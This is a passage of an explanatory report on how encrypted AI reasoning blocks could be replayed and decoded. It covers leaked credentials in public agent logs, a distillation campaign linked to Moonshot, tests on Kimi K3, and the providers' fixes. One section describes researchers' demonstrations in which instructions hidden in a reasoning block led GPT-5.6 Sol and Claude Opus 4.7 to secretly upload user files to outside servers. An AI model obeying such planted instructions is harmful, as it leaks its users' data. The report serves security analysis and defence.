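Of the 704 items from genuine sessions, 64 appeared nowhere in the visible history. Panfilov and colleagues suggest that some users had deleted these items from the readable text before publishing, or that the model had drawn them from memory saved in earlier sessions. They cannot tell which explanation applies to which item. Some cases may also be decoder errors, because a key copied with one wrong character would match nothing in the visible history.

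The other 640 items also appeared in the readable part of the log. In the logs as their owners published them, the flaw therefore newly exposed at most 64 items, including 11 API keys, 3 access tokens and 2 passwords. Panfilov and colleagues reply that this share is not the main concern, because all 62 API keys would still have been in the blocks even if every user had cleaned the visible text perfectly. They are right about what cleaning could achieve, and the point matters most to careful users who thought they had removed everything.

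The overlap is also evidence that the decoded text is genuine. Fifty-one of the 62 API keys appeared in the visible logs too, and a decoder model making up plausible reasoning would almost certainly not have invented the same long random strings.

The researchers could also check their results on ClawBench, because they knew the invented person's details in advance. They examined 75 public runs by Claude Opus 4.7 and 81 by GPT-5.5 on the same tasks. The person's email address appeared in both models' reasoning, but a password or session token appeared only in Opus's. GPT-5.5 may never have written either down, so this doesn't show that its blocks were harder to decode.

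### Whether the keys worked, and what happened to the data

The researchers do not report testing whether any of the credentials still worked. They call some of their examples "live", but the scan cannot show how many of the 126 credentials would have let an attacker in. There is a good reason not to test them, because that would mean logging in to strangers' accounts. The researchers told the second labelling model to judge only the form of a value and to ignore any statement that a key had expired or was just for testing. They do not report that a person checked the labels.

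Dylan Ayrey of Truffle Security did count working credentials, and reports 221,303 of them in 6,003 public datasets in *Scanning 7.6 Petabytes of Hugging Face Training Data for Secrets*. That scan covered every public dataset on the site, so its total is not comparable with the number of secrets Panfilov and colleagues found in encrypted blocks, but it shows that people publish far more secrets through ordinary carelessness.

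Even so, a few credentials can do a lot of damage. In November 2026 the coding-tool company Cursor, in *An update on our recent security incident*, described a break-in that began with stored agent logs. An attacker used a leaked access key to copy logs that Cursor had shared with a supplier. A small number contained unredacted credentials, which the attacker used to get into some of Cursor's business software, and from there into archived source code and customer support emails. Later the attacker used another stolen credential to distribute a malicious copy of a Claude Code extension, which up to 5,000 users may have received. The attacker got this far even though, according to Cursor, less than 0.01% of customers had API credentials exposed. Cursor's account does not mention encrypted reasoning.

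Panfilov and colleagues say they extracted and labelled the private items in an isolated environment and deleted the secrets as soon as they had counted them. This protects the people concerned, but it also means nobody can check the labels against the full data. The paper still prints a few excerpts, with parts of the values masked. Before publishing, the researchers shared their preliminary findings with the model companies, as well as with Hugging Face and Microsoft, which owns GitHub. In their account of the ethics, they do not mention contacting the people whose credentials they had found.

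Those people chose to publish their logs but did not knowingly publish the reasoning in them. The researchers could have demonstrated the danger without reading anyone's secrets by using only the invented ClawBench person. But that would not have shown that real users were affected, and the companies could have dismissed the warning more easily.

### Instructions hidden in a shared log

Long agent runs are expensive, so a developer may prefer to resume someone else's published run rather than start from scratch. To do this, the developer has to give a model encrypted reasoning blocks that the developer cannot read.

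An attacker could exploit this by sharing a log with a harmful instruction inside one of its blocks. This would be a prompt injection, an instruction that someone smuggles into a model's input. Such instructions normally sit in a web page or document, where a person or a filter could spot them, but this one would sit in a genuine block that the server would accept and the model might trust more than text from a web page. Matthew Green had warned in May that a replayed block could make a chatbot behave unpredictably, and Panfilov and colleagues showed that it could make a model do something specific.

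The researchers tried this in two settings. In the first, a user asked GPT-5.6 Sol for a short program to edit a presentation, and Sol wrote one that made the edit but also uploaded the presentation to an outside server. In the second, Claude Opus 4.7 resumed a long run from PostTrainBench, a test in which agents try to improve other models by training them further. Opus kept notes on its research methods in a file and sent the file to an outside server after each change.

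The instruction was invisible in both cases, but its effects could be detected. A user who read Sol's program closely could have found the upload, and a company that monitored its agents' network connections could have noticed Opus's transfers, though many users check neither. A monitor that covered only the conversation would have recorded an odd action without the instruction that caused it, which makes the action harder to recognise as an attack.

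The researchers report no success rate and no real attack of this kind, so their demonstrations show that the danger existed but not how likely a model was to obey. The risk was greatest for people who resumed logs from strangers. People who only read a published log did not face this risk, because they never gave the log's blocks to a model.

### What the researchers advise

Panfilov and colleagues advise removing every reasoning block from an agent log before publishing it if the agent had access to private information. Replacing the secrets in the visible text is not enough. They also advise against keeping raw logs that contain these blocks in shared folders or code repositories, even after the readable parts have been cleaned. They expect private logs to contain more secrets than public ones, particularly when agents work on systems that a business depends on. They did not test this,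 but people tend to keep their most sensitive work private.

Once the blocks are removed, others can still read the log, but a model can no longer resume the run with its earlier reasoning. People who only want to pass on what an agent learned may be able to share written reflections instead of the log. *Federation over Harness* (2026) compares the two. A pattern search found 10 secrets and 310 identifying details, such as usernames and server addresses, in the raw logs, and a language model found a few more. Neither method found any in the reflections. The comparison covers only one application's logs.

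Deleting the blocks from logs that are already public may be too late, because someone could have copied or decoded them while the companies' servers still allowed it. The owner of a log cannot read the blocks to check which secrets they contain, so Panfilov and colleagues advise treating everything the model reasoned about as potentially disclosed, including anything that never appeared in the visible text. That means replacing every password and key the agent could have seen.

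## Was the weakness used to copy models?

OpenAI says that people used the weakness in July 2026 to collect its models' hidden reasoning, but nobody has shown publicly that a company then trained a model on it. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, from 30 September 2026, describes the activity as consistent with distillation. OpenAI linked part of it to Moonshot AI, the Chinese company that makes the Kimi models. Panfilov and colleagues separately looked for signs of Claude's reasoning in Moonshot's Kimi K3. They found some unusual similarities but say these cannot establish distillation.

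### What a student model learns from a trace

A language model learns by predicting the next token of its training text and adjusting its weights when it predicts badly. In distillation, a stronger "teacher" model writes that text, and the "student" learns to imitate it. An answer without the reasoning behind it gives the student little to learn from. In the factoring example, the training text would contain the number 8,139,881 and the factors 1,627 and 5,003, but not the search that found them, so the student could memorise the factors without getting better at factoring.

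If the text includes the trace, the student also learns to predict each step of the search: which primes the teacher tried, what it did when one failed, and how it checked the result. The student can then use the same procedure on other numbers. Panfilov and colleagues argue that ordinary next-token training can therefore copy how the teacher breaks up a problem, which the student would otherwise have to infer from the result. They also cite work by Javaheri and colleagues in which traces helped a student reach correct solutions it had previously been unlikely to find.

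Distillation also works without the stronger model's reasoning traces. In *How to Steal Reasoning Without Reasoning Traces*, Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov (2026) trained a small model on reasoning reconstructed from GPT-5 mini's answers and summaries. It scored 77.6% on a set of mathematics problems, compared with 56.8% after training on the answers and summaries alone. Panfilov and colleagues cite a smaller gain for the same line of work, from 68.4% to 76.0%, with GPT-5.4 mini as the teacher.

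Hiding the traces made copying harder but did not prevent it. Someone who decoded the encrypted blocks would have had something close to the original reasoning, which should be better training material than a reconstruction. Panfilov and colleagues report no experiment that trained a student model on decoded traces, so it is unknown how much better.

### The price of 10,000 traces

Panfilov and colleagues estimate that using Claude Haiku 4.5 to decode 10,000 traces of 12,000 tokens each would have cost only about $720. Haiku would have had to read 120 million tokens, at $1 per million ($120), and write the same number, at $5 per million ($600). The paper gives only the total, but these prices produce the same figure.

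The estimate leaves out the cost of producing the reasoning. An attacker who wanted traces on chosen questions also had to pay for the strong model to write those 120 million tokens, at a higher price per token than Haiku's, so most of the bill would probably have come from the strong model. The estimate also assumes that the decoder gets each trace right the first time. OpenAI's blocks would have cost more to decode than estimated, because GPT-5.6 Luna needed much more work than Haiku.

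An attacker could avoid the larger cost by taking blocks from published agent logs. The researchers' scan of such logs covered more than thirty times the number of blocks in the estimate. But the attacker could not choose the questions, and reasoning about a stranger's routine coding task may be of little use as training data.

### What OpenAI saw in July

OpenAI dates the earliest activity to the first week of July. Johnson (2026) reports in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* that the activity began at a low level on 1 July and grew until 24 and 25 July, when OpenAI counted 16,000 prompts from 4,000 users that fitted the same extraction pattern. By 28 July the number of suspicious users had reached 15,000, and OpenAI says it "fully disrupted" the campaign that day.

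The 16,000 prompts are thus a count for only two days of the campaign. The headline of *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign* (Downing, 2026) gives the same numbers as requests that OpenAI logged "before cutoff", which readers could easily mistake for a total.

According to Johnson, the operators copied encrypted reasoning from one conversation and asked the model in another to write it out in plain text. This method relies on the same weakness that Panfilov and colleagues used, which is that an encrypted block works outside its original session. Johnson does not say whether the operators also switched to a weaker model. They may not have needed one, at least for some of OpenAI's models.

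OpenAI says the operators did not break its encryption, compromise a database or gain direct access to stored user conversations. This fits how the attack works, and it means the campaign, as OpenAI describes it, threatened the company's trade secrets more than its customers' privacy. The statement does not rule out that some of the blocks came from published logs, which an attacker could have copied without accessing OpenAI's storage.

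16,000 prompts is a small number compared with other alleged distillation campaigns. CyberScoop reported in July that Anthropic had accused Alibaba of running 28.8 million interactions with Claude over six weeks, through 25,000 fraudulent accounts. But an attempt to extract a trace can yield much more than an ordinary question. If every prompt on those two days had produced a full trace, the operators would have collected more traces than the 10,000 in the cost estimate. Johnson does not say how many attempts succeeded.

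Users sent only four of the prompts each on average, so a company that looked at each account separately could easily have missed the pattern. The 4,000 users also may not have been 4,000 different people. Johnson cites security experts, including some at Google, who say Chinese companies buy thousands of accounts on black or grey markets and use them to send large numbers of requests.

OpenAI also said that other companies' models had the same vulnerability. It shared information about the campaign with groups such as the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI safety. OpenAI's account covers only its own service, so it does not show whether anyone ran a similar campaign against Claude or Gemini.

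### How the dates fit together

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 29 May | Matthew Green reports that OpenAI and Anthropic accept blocks from other sessions and accounts |
| 1 July | The campaign's earliest activity, according to Johnson |
| Early July | Panfilov and colleagues run their tests |
| 24–25 July | OpenAI counts 16,000 prompts from 4,000 users |
| 28 July | OpenAI disrupts the campaign |
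| 10 August | Panfilov and colleagues publish their paper |
| 30 September | OpenAI describes the campaign publicly |

The campaign ended before the August paper came out, so its publication cannot have given the operators the idea. The campaign began about a month after Green's post, but none of the sources says that the operators had read it. They could have found the weakness independently, because anyone who held a block could try sending it somewhere else.

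The researchers were testing OpenAI's models in the same weeks. The sources do not say whether OpenAI noticed those tests or included any of them in its counts. Johnson writes that outside researchers reported a similar vulnerability to OpenAI in August. If that date is right, OpenAI had stopped the campaign before it received their report.

### The link to Moonshot

According to Johnson, OpenAI attributed a "core cluster" of the activity to people working on behalf of Moonshot. OpenAI said it was unclear whether the rest was related, and it named nobody else. Without the cluster's size, readers cannot tell whether Moonshot's alleged share was most of the 16,000 prompts or a small part.

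Johnson found no technical evidence for the attribution in OpenAI's report. When CyberScoop asked for more, the company declined "for security reasons". That may be a good reason, because publishing the clues that identified a group would help it hide next time. OpenAI may well know who was responsible, since it can see account records and network traffic that outsiders cannot, but nobody else can check the claim.

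Johnson asked Moonshot for comment, and his article contains no reply. Moonshot also did not answer CyberScoop's questions about an earlier accusation before the outlet published its article in July. That month, the Chinese government rejected US claims that Moonshot had taken technology from Anthropic and insisted that China's AI sector had made its progress independently, according to The News International's *Why China is rejecting US claims that Moonshot AI stole Anthropic technology* (2026). The government was not responding to OpenAI's accusation, which became public two months later.

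Anthropic gave more of its reasons when it accused Moonshot in February 2026. Its *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* says that Moonshot used hundreds of fraudulent accounts and that request details matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. Moonshot allegedly later tried to extract and reconstruct Claude's reasoning traces. If this is accurate, Moonshot wanted hidden reasoning months before Green published his post, which makes OpenAI's accusation more plausible but does not confirm it.

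### Did Moonshot train Kimi K3 on American models?

In July, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios made a broader accusation that Moonshot had run large-scale distillation and gained access to banned Nvidia chips. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said it was too early to tell whether Moonshot had trained Kimi K3 on OpenAI's outputs, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s Brockman Says Kimi K3 Is ‘Pretty Good,’ Won’t Confirm Distillation*. Other researchers pointed to the lack of evidence, and some to Kimi K3's own technical innovations, as Shen reported in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (2026).

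Kimi K3 already existed when Shen's article appeared on 23 July, so reasoning collected through the 16,000 prompts OpenAI counted for 24 and 25 July came too late for that version of the model. Reasoning from the smaller number of requests earlier in the month could have contributed only if Moonshot had used it very quickly.

In September, three US agencies supported the accusation about Kimi K3. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026) states that Moonshot extracted significant data from Claude Fable 5 to train the model. The advisory also lists extracting reasoning among the methods Chinese companies use. Its passage on Moonshot names the American models and the skills Moonshot allegedly copied, such as mathematics and software engineering, but does not explain how the agencies know.

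Even if the agencies are right, their account does not show that Moonshot used encrypted blocks. No other Claude model could use Fable 5's blocks in the July tests, so Moonshot would have had to get the reasoning from Fable 5 itself, or train on its visible answers. The agencies also do not list Opus 4.8 or any GPT-5.6 model, the main examples in the August paper, among the models they say Moonshot copied.

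### The tests on Kimi K3

Kimi K3 is an open-weight model, so anyone can download its weights and run it. This lets a researcher write the first few words of its reasoning and have it continue from there. Panfilov and colleagues used this to test whether Claude's reasoning had an unusual effect on Kimi K3.

They took 30 problems from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions for AI models. Half were in science, technology, engineering or mathematics (STEM). For each problem, they placed the first 1% of a decoded Opus 4.8 trace at the start of Kimi K3's reasoning. Kimi K3 then wrote the rest of the reasoning and the entire visible answer. In the examples they printed, 1% was four to ten tokens.

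One problem concerned six points on a line. Opus's trace began with a description of it as a known competition problem, and the researchers gave Kimi K3 only the first four tokens of that trace, "This is a known". Kimi K3's answer then opened with the same heading as Opus's, "Setting Up Coordinates", and worked out the positions of the points in a similar list. Without those tokens, its answer began with an ordinary sentence and a set of equations.

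To measure similarity, the researchers counted the single tokens, pairs and triples that an answer shared with the first 100 tokens of Opus's answer. In the example above, the overlap was 0.80 with the four tokens and 0.18 without them, the largest difference among the examples they showed in detail.

The researchers also generated many answers to each problem. They scored the closest match in batches of 1, 10, 50 and 100 answers, then averaged the results. The published averages therefore reflect Kimi K3's most Opus-like answers, and its typical answer was less similar. The researchers selected answers the same way with and without the borrowed reasoning, so this does not make the comparison unfair.

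They repeated the test with another open-weight model, Inkling, and then had Kimi K3 and Inkling start each other's reasoning. Each row below gives the overlap with the answers of the model that supplied the opening words, first without those words and then with them:

| Model tested | Source of the opening words | STEM problems | Other problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | Opus 4.8 | 0.160 → 0.305 | 0.203 → 0.289 |
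| Inkling | Opus 4.8 | 0.205 → 0.217 | 0.239 → 0.241 |
| Kimi K3 | Inkling | 0.337 → 0.359 | 0.263 → 0.272 |
| Inkling | Kimi K3 | 0.411 → 0.414 | 0.306 → 0.320 |

With Opus's opening words, Kimi K3's answers moved closer to Opus's on 29 of the 30 problems. Only the two increases for Kimi K3 with Opus were statistically significant, and they remained so after the researchers corrected for making eight comparisons.

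Inkling hardly changed when it received Opus's opening words, so those words do not shift every model towards Claude's style. Kimi K3 hardly changed when it received Inkling's opening words, which suggests that it does not simply imitate whichever model starts its reasoning. This second control is weaker than it looks because Kimi K3 already had an overlap of 0.337 with Inkling on STEM problems before the researchers intervened, so the overlap may have had less room to increase.

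The researchers also measured the probability that different models assigned to passages of decoded reasoning from Opus and from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.AI, predicted these passages much better than Inkling or DeepSeek-V4-Flash did. In a third set of tests, the researchers gave models a short opening to continue. An opening from Opus made the reasoning of Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2 more like Opus's, and one from Sol made Kimi K3's more like Sol's. Inkling and the older DeepSeek-V3.1 showed no comparable change. To check whether any opening would have the same effect, the researchers also gave models openings from their own earlier reasoning.

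### Other explanations for the similarity

One might expect these results if Moonshot had trained Kimi K3 on Claude's reasoning together with its answers. Kimi K3 would have learned to associate the two, so a few words of the reasoning might be enough to make it answer in Claude's style. But the same results could also have other causes.

Kimi K3 may have two writing styles and switch between them depending on the opening words. In the printed examples, its own reasoning consists of clipped notes, and its answers seldom have headings. After an opening from Opus, it reasons in fuller sentences and then writes an answer divided into sections. Any opening in ordinary prose might have the same effect, even one Claude didn't write. Openings written by people, or by several other models that reason in full sentences, would help test this.

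Kimi K3 could also have learned Claude's style from public material. Claude's answers are widely available online, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet used to return its full reasoning. Opus 4.8 may reason much like earlier Claude models, so Kimi K3's similarity to its traces does not mean that anyone collected them.

Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2 might also have predicted Claude's reasoning well without having seen any of it, because more capable models tend to predict most kinds of text better. Greater capability would not explain why Kimi K3's visible answers changed, so those answers are the more interesting evidence.

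Even if the tests proved that Moonshot had trained on Claude's hidden reasoning, they would not show how it got the reasoning. It could have replayed encrypted blocks or persuaded a strong model to reveal its reasoning directly, a method that sometimes worked.

Panfilov and colleagues state that their analysis "cannot causally establish distillation". They did it after the companies had fixed the flaw, so they could use only the traces they had already collected. Their problem set was small and came mostly from benchmarks, the decoded traces may contain errors, and they did not control all the settings under which the open models ran. Co-author Joachim Schaeffer told The Stack that it would be a big deal if any lab could train on the raw reasoning of the leading models. He said of the team's own findings that "there's no proof" this had happened.

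## What did the companies fix, and what can a fix not reach?

By the time Panfilov and colleagues published their paper on 10 August 2026, their attack no longer worked against Anthropic, OpenAI or Google. Anthropic and OpenAI have since further restricted where an encrypted reasoning block works, and added filters and training against attempts to extract reasoning. These restrictions can keep a block out of the wrong conversation, account or model, but the model that is meant to use the block can still read the reasoning and repeat it.

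### The disclosure

Before publishing, the researchers shared their preliminary findings with the three model companies, Hugging Face and Microsoft. They also gave the model companies their extraction methods. Panfilov and colleagues write on Snyk's research site that all three model companies acknowledged the report. In May, Anthropic had seen no security implications in Green's replays, and OpenAI had been unable to reproduce his results. It probably helped that the researchers could now recover whole traces.

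The quick response is some evidence that the flaw was serious, but not the proof they take it to be. OpenAI already had another reason to act, because it had spent part of July stopping a campaign that used the same weakness.

According to the paper, the attacks it describes could no longer reproduce its main extraction results as of August 2026. This leaves open whether a different attack would have worked. On Snyk's site, the researchers write more cautiously that the companies have "largely" mitigated the vulnerability, and mention that other people responded by reporting similar techniques.

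### What each company changed

The researchers attribute the fixes mainly to stricter checks on the blocks. They give the example of a server that mixes session details into a block so that it works only in its original conversation and with its original model. They do not say which company did this, or whether the companies told them about it or they inferred it from the blocks that the servers rejected.

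The description fits OpenAI at least in part. Johnson reports that the company fixed a bug that let users take encrypted data from one conversation and decrypt it in another. It also banned accounts, tightened its controls on new sign-ups and expanded its network monitoring. Johnson does not date the fix. If the August report he mentions came from Panfilov and colleagues, OpenAI had at most ten days between that report and their paper. It could have started on the fix earlier, when it disrupted the campaign on 28 July.

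The description fits Anthropic less well. According to Anthropic's documentation from December 2026, blocks from Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Haiku 4.5 still work in every Claude model. Haiku 4.5 can therefore still receive Opus 4.8's reasoning, as it did in the researchers' main example. Unless Anthropic banned such transfers in August and later allowed them again, something else stopped the attack, perhaps a filter or a change in how Haiku responds.

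Anthropic's best-documented defence also came too late to explain the August result. In its help article, Anthropic describes a check on the conversation before a block. The check applies to six newer models, and on four of them it covers only accounts created on or after 31 August. The researchers tested none of those six models in July.

The evidence that Google stopped the attack comes mostly from the researchers' statement. They list Google among the companies that acknowledged the report and stopped the attack, but they do not describe its fix separately. In July, each of the six Gemini models they compared could use blocks from all the others.

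### Storing the reasoning on the server

The most thorough change Panfilov and colleagues propose is to stop giving customers the reasoning at all. The company would store the trace on its own server and send the customer a random identifier for it, much as OpenAI already does for customers who allow storage. Published agent logs would then contain the identifier instead of the trace, and the company could delete the corresponding trace.

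Panfilov and colleagues overstate the protection when they write that this design "fundamentally precludes replay and extraction attacks". A stranger could copy an identifier from a log as easily as an encrypted block, so the server would still have to check who was using it and in which conversation. Storage makes that check easier, because the server can keep the owner's name next to the trace, but the company still has to build the check.

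The researchers name database costs, storage and a more complicated API as the drawbacks. Storage may not be the largest of these, since a billion encrypted blocks the size of the one in their factoring example (36,180 characters) would take up about 36 terabytes. Zero Data Retention is a harder problem, because the company has promised those customers not to store their traces.

A company could also delete each trace as soon as the model finishes its turn, instead of storing or returning it. Several providers offer this, according to the paper, and the Chinese Qwen models have a setting for it. Attackers would have no block to steal, but the model would begin every turn without its earlier reasoning and might have to repeat it.

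### Binding a block to its conversation

If customers continue to hold the blocks, the paper recommends binding each block to a user or conversation by putting an identifier inside the encrypted package. According to the paper, it is unclear why the companies had not already done this. The paper also recommends including the exact prompt and the preceding conversation when calculating the authentication tag.

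A simplified scheme of this kind, which also chains each block to the one before it, can be written as:

tᵢ = MAC(k; u, m, hᵢ, cᵢ, tᵢ₋₁)

MAC stands for "message authentication code", a calculation that turns a secret key and some data into a tag. The symbols have these meanings:

- tᵢ is the tag on block number i.
- k is the company's secret key.
- u is the customer's account.
- m is the model.
- hᵢ is a hash, or short fingerprint, of all the visible messages before block i. Changing one character of those messages changes the fingerprint.
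- cᵢ is the encrypted reasoning in block i.
- tᵢ₋₁ is the tag on the previous block. The first block has no predecessor, so the server uses a fixed starting value, t₀.

Suppose a user asks a model to find a bug, then to patch it, then to write a test for the patch. Each turn produces one block, and the server calculates three tags:

- t₁ = MAC(k; u, m, h₁, c₁, t₀)
- t₂ = MAC(k; u, m, h₂, c₂, t₁)
- t₃ = MAC(k; u, m, h₃, c₃, t₂)

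If an attacker copies the third block into a new conversation, the server recalculates the tag using that conversation. The messages are different, so their fingerprint is h′ instead of h₃. No block comes before this one, so the server uses t₀ instead of t₂. The result, MAC(k; u, m, h′, c₃, t₀), does not match the t₃ attached to the block, so the server rejects the block. The attacker cannot produce a correct tag without k.

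The same calculation catches other changes to the three-block session:

| What the user's software sends | What no longer matches | Blocks that fail |
|---|---|---|
| The session without block 2 | The previous tag for block 3 | Block 3 |
| The session with its first message edited | All three fingerprints | All three |
| The whole session from another account | The account | All three |
| The whole session to another model | The model | All three |
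| The whole session, unchanged, with a new message at the end | Nothing | None |

A conversation identifier alone could not replace the fingerprint. Because the API is stateless, the user's software would have to send the identifier with each request, so it could attach an old identifier to a new conversation. The software cannot, however, make a new conversation produce the old fingerprint.

### Why strict binding gets in developers' way

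Legitimate software also edits conversations. Long sessions eventually exceed the amount of text a model can read, so developers replace the early turns with a summary, a process called compaction. In the scheme above, compaction changes the fingerprint for every later block and makes all of those blocks useless. Anthropic expects compaction by customers' own software to be the most common reason developers have to change their programs.

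Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Fable 5.1*, a guide for developers, lists less obvious edits that have the same effect. Some programs insert a temporary reminder into an earlier message and remove it on the next request. Others change the model's tools partway through a task. Even an unedited conversation can fail the check if it links to an image and the website later serves a different picture at the same address.

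Anthropic lets some of these changes be made by its own server, which can shorten a conversation without invalidating the remaining blocks. Developers can add instructions or change tools partway through without rewriting earlier turns. They can also remove blocks starting with the oldest. The simplified scheme would not allow this, because block 2 needs the tag from block 1. But removing a block from the middle invalidates every later block.

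A developer who returns to the second turn and tries a different patch can keep the first two blocks, because nothing before them has changed, and the new third block follows the second. Combining two branches is harder, because reasoning from the abandoned attempt will not work in the new one, where the messages before it are different.

Switching models is the hardest case for binding, because both honest developers and attackers do it. The paper suggests that servers could reject every block from another model. Anthropic chose a one-way rule for Claude Fable 5.1, which can read blocks from earlier Claude models, though they can't read its blocks. A conversation keeps its reasoning when it moves to Fable 5.1, but if it then moves to an earlier model, it continues without Fable 5.1's reasoning, and the earlier model may have to repeat that work.

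### Blocks that are already public

Binding does little to protect the blocks in old agent logs. Their tags do not cover an account or a conversation, so the server has nothing to compare with the new request. It can either keep accepting these blocks or reject them.

Panfilov and colleagues propose that companies track individual blocks and revoke any that appear in a suspicious pattern, such as the same block arriving in many unrelated sessions. They expect users to notice almost nothing, which is plausible if only a few blocks are revoked. But a company can revoke a block only after it spots the pattern, and by then someone may have read the contents.

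Retiring the key would protect even blocks the company does not know about. Once a server refuses to use an old key, every block encrypted with it becomes unreadable, including copies on strangers' computers. But people who saved their sessions honestly would also lose the reasoning in them, though they would keep the visible conversation. This would affect more people if one key covers all of a company's customers. Google Cloud tells developers that its signatures never expire, so Google could not retire an old key without breaking that promise.

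If a company regularly retired old keys, a leaked block would be dangerous only until its key was retired, and the company could warn customers how long a saved session would keep its reasoning. The researchers propose this, but their description of the August fixes mentions stricter checks on blocks and does not mention retired keys, so blocks published before August may still be readable. Retiring a key also would not protect text that someone has already decoded.

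### Anthropic's defences

Anthropic calls its binding "preserved thinking". Its developer documentation lists three things to which a block can be tied: everything that came before it in the conversation, a set of models that can read it and, for some models, an account. Anthropic introduced the conversation and account checks in stages:

| Models | Accounts subject to the conversation check | Blocks also tied to the account? |
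|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2, Claude Mythos 5.2 | All | Yes |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, Claude Haiku 5.5 | Created on or after 31 August 2026 | Yes |
| Claude Fable 5.1, Claude Opus 5.5 | Created on or after 31 August 2026 | No |

Anthropic began with new accounts because it saw the most abuse there. This also spared existing customers from having to rewrite their software immediately. But older accounts can still edit conversations on four of the six models, so Anthropic has to rely more on its other defences there.

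If someone has changed the conversation, the server returns an error unless the developer has chosen to have the affected blocks removed. If a block comes from an unlinked account, the server removes it and continues with the request. Anthropic says the account check protects people whose transcripts leak and stops distillers from moving their collected transcripts to new accounts after a ban.

On 12 October, Anthropic wrote in *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) that its new methods had cut the data harvested by distillers by around 90% to 99%. According to the Reuters report in Deccan Chronicle, *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026), the percentages refer to the number of reasoning tokens that distillers extract, which Anthropic says is now 10 to 100 times lower than before.

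Anthropic says the claim rests on "early evidence". The range is wide, since distillers still get ten times as much at one end as at the other. Anthropic can also count only the extraction it detects, so any method it missed would make the figures look better. The claim covers distillers' extraction of reasoning in general and does not isolate the effect of tying blocks to a conversation.

Binding is one of three layers of protection that 许 describes in *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*, an article on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn. The second is a two-stage classifier that detects and blocks attempts to extract reasoning. The third discourages repeated attempts by tightening usage limits on accounts that keep trying and by charging for requests that Anthropic's safeguards block. Anthropic resumed these charges on 24 September, but only for safeguards that wrongly block fewer than 0.1% of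 requests. It has also banned tens of thousands of accounts linked to distillation, some less than two hours after an attack began.

An error rate just under 0.1% could still affect a large customer. If the errors were spread evenly across customers, a business that sent a million harmless requests could have almost 1,000 of them blocked and would still have to pay for them. Anthropic acknowledges that legitimate users bear some of the burden.

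Anthropic also says it gave up meaningful revenue by turning away distillers who would have paid for trillions of tokens. At Claude Haiku 4.5's prices, a trillion tokens would bring in $1 million to $5 million, and the stronger models cost more. Anthropic points out that companies therefore have a financial reason to do nothing. It wants other developers to adopt similar defences, because distillers can otherwise move to a less protected model.

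According to 许, Anthropic also found that a student model trained on complete traces from Opus 4.8 scored 80.4% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems, compared with 71.8% for a student trained on summarised traces. The gap of 8.6 percentage points helps explain why Anthropic protects the exact wording. Binding does not stop distillers from training on the summaries, though judging how much the student learned from them requires its score before training.

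### OpenAI's extraction tests

OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, published on 20 November, describes the company's defences, which combine training, safeguards on individual requests, detection of coordinated campaigns and enforcement against the accounts involved. O'Shei's *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (2026) summarises the technical changes. If a user or an agent edits an earlier message, OpenAI's API drops the reasoning that came after it. Classifiers also check for hidden reasoning in what a model is about to send to an outside tool.

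OpenAI attacked its own models to test how well they resist extraction. Attempts to extract reasoning from earlier requests succeeded an average of 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% against GPT-6.2 Astra, according to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 (*OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表*, 2026).

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, after the August fixes, yet more than half of the attacks in the test succeeded against it at first. The fixes had stopped the attack in the paper, but they evidently had not made OpenAI's newer models resistant to extraction in general. GPT-6 Astra may have been less vulnerable in practice than in the test if OpenAI switched off some of its other defences to test the model more directly.

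The test measured how often the attacks OpenAI chose succeeded, not how many real attackers succeed, and a new kind of attack could succeed more often than any in the test. Still, the improvement would matter a great deal to anyone making many attempts. OpenAI counted 16,000 prompts on 24 and 25 July. If the test's success rates applied to that many attempts, about 8,600 would succeed against GPT-6 Astra and 32 against GPT-6.2 Astra.

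DoNews' *OpenAI发布对抗性蒸馏防御措施，推理链提取成功率大幅下降* (2026), a Chinese news item, also reports that the success rate for extracting reasoning produced in the current request fell from 22.9% to 0.9% in tests with six attack models. A language model wrote the item, so the figures may be unreliable. If they are right, they measure a case where binding cannot help, because the model outputs its reasoning before any block leaves the server.

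Like Anthropic, OpenAI trained student models to see what exact traces add. O'Shei reports that students trained on exact traces for coding and defensive security work outperformed students trained on summaries. OpenAI argues from this result that stolen traces could spread skills that are also useful for attacking computer systems.

### What encryption cannot hide

In the last row of the table of changes to a session, the user sends the whole conversation back unchanged and adds a message. All the blocks are valid because an ordinary conversation continues the same way. The new message can ask the model to repeat its reasoning.

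No form of encryption can prevent this, because a model must receive its earlier reasoning in readable form to continue from it. Stronger encryption would protect a block on the user's computer and on its way to the server, but not after the server decrypts it. Storing the trace on the server has the same limit. Panfilov and colleagues therefore call encrypted reasoning "semi-hidden".

Binding improves security by limiting which model an attacker can use. If only the source model accepts a block, the attacker has to get that model to reveal the reasoning and can no longer turn to a less protected one.

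Refusal training gives weaker assurance than encryption. An attacker without the key has no practical way to decrypt a properly encrypted block, however often they try, but a model that refuses 499 requests out of 500 may still comply with the next one. Filters and account bans can limit the number of attempts, but they also depend on recognising an attack. For this reason, Panfilov and colleagues recommend refusal training together with binding, and urge companies to include their cheapest and oldest models.

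However well the companies have done this, the researchers advise users never to treat an encrypted reasoning block as a safe place for secrets.

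## What did the hidden reasoning contain, and should it be hidden?

The hidden reasoning was several times longer than the summaries users saw, and some of it differed from the summaries' account of how the model had worked. In the examples that Panfilov and colleagues published, one model stated its answer before working it out, another wrote notes that are hard to follow, and in a third case the reasoning contained harmful detail although the reply was harmless. OpenAI argues that companies should hide exact reasoning traces because they help others copy dangerous skills, and its own experiments partly support this. Critics reply that users need the traces to check what a model is doing.

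### What the summaries left out

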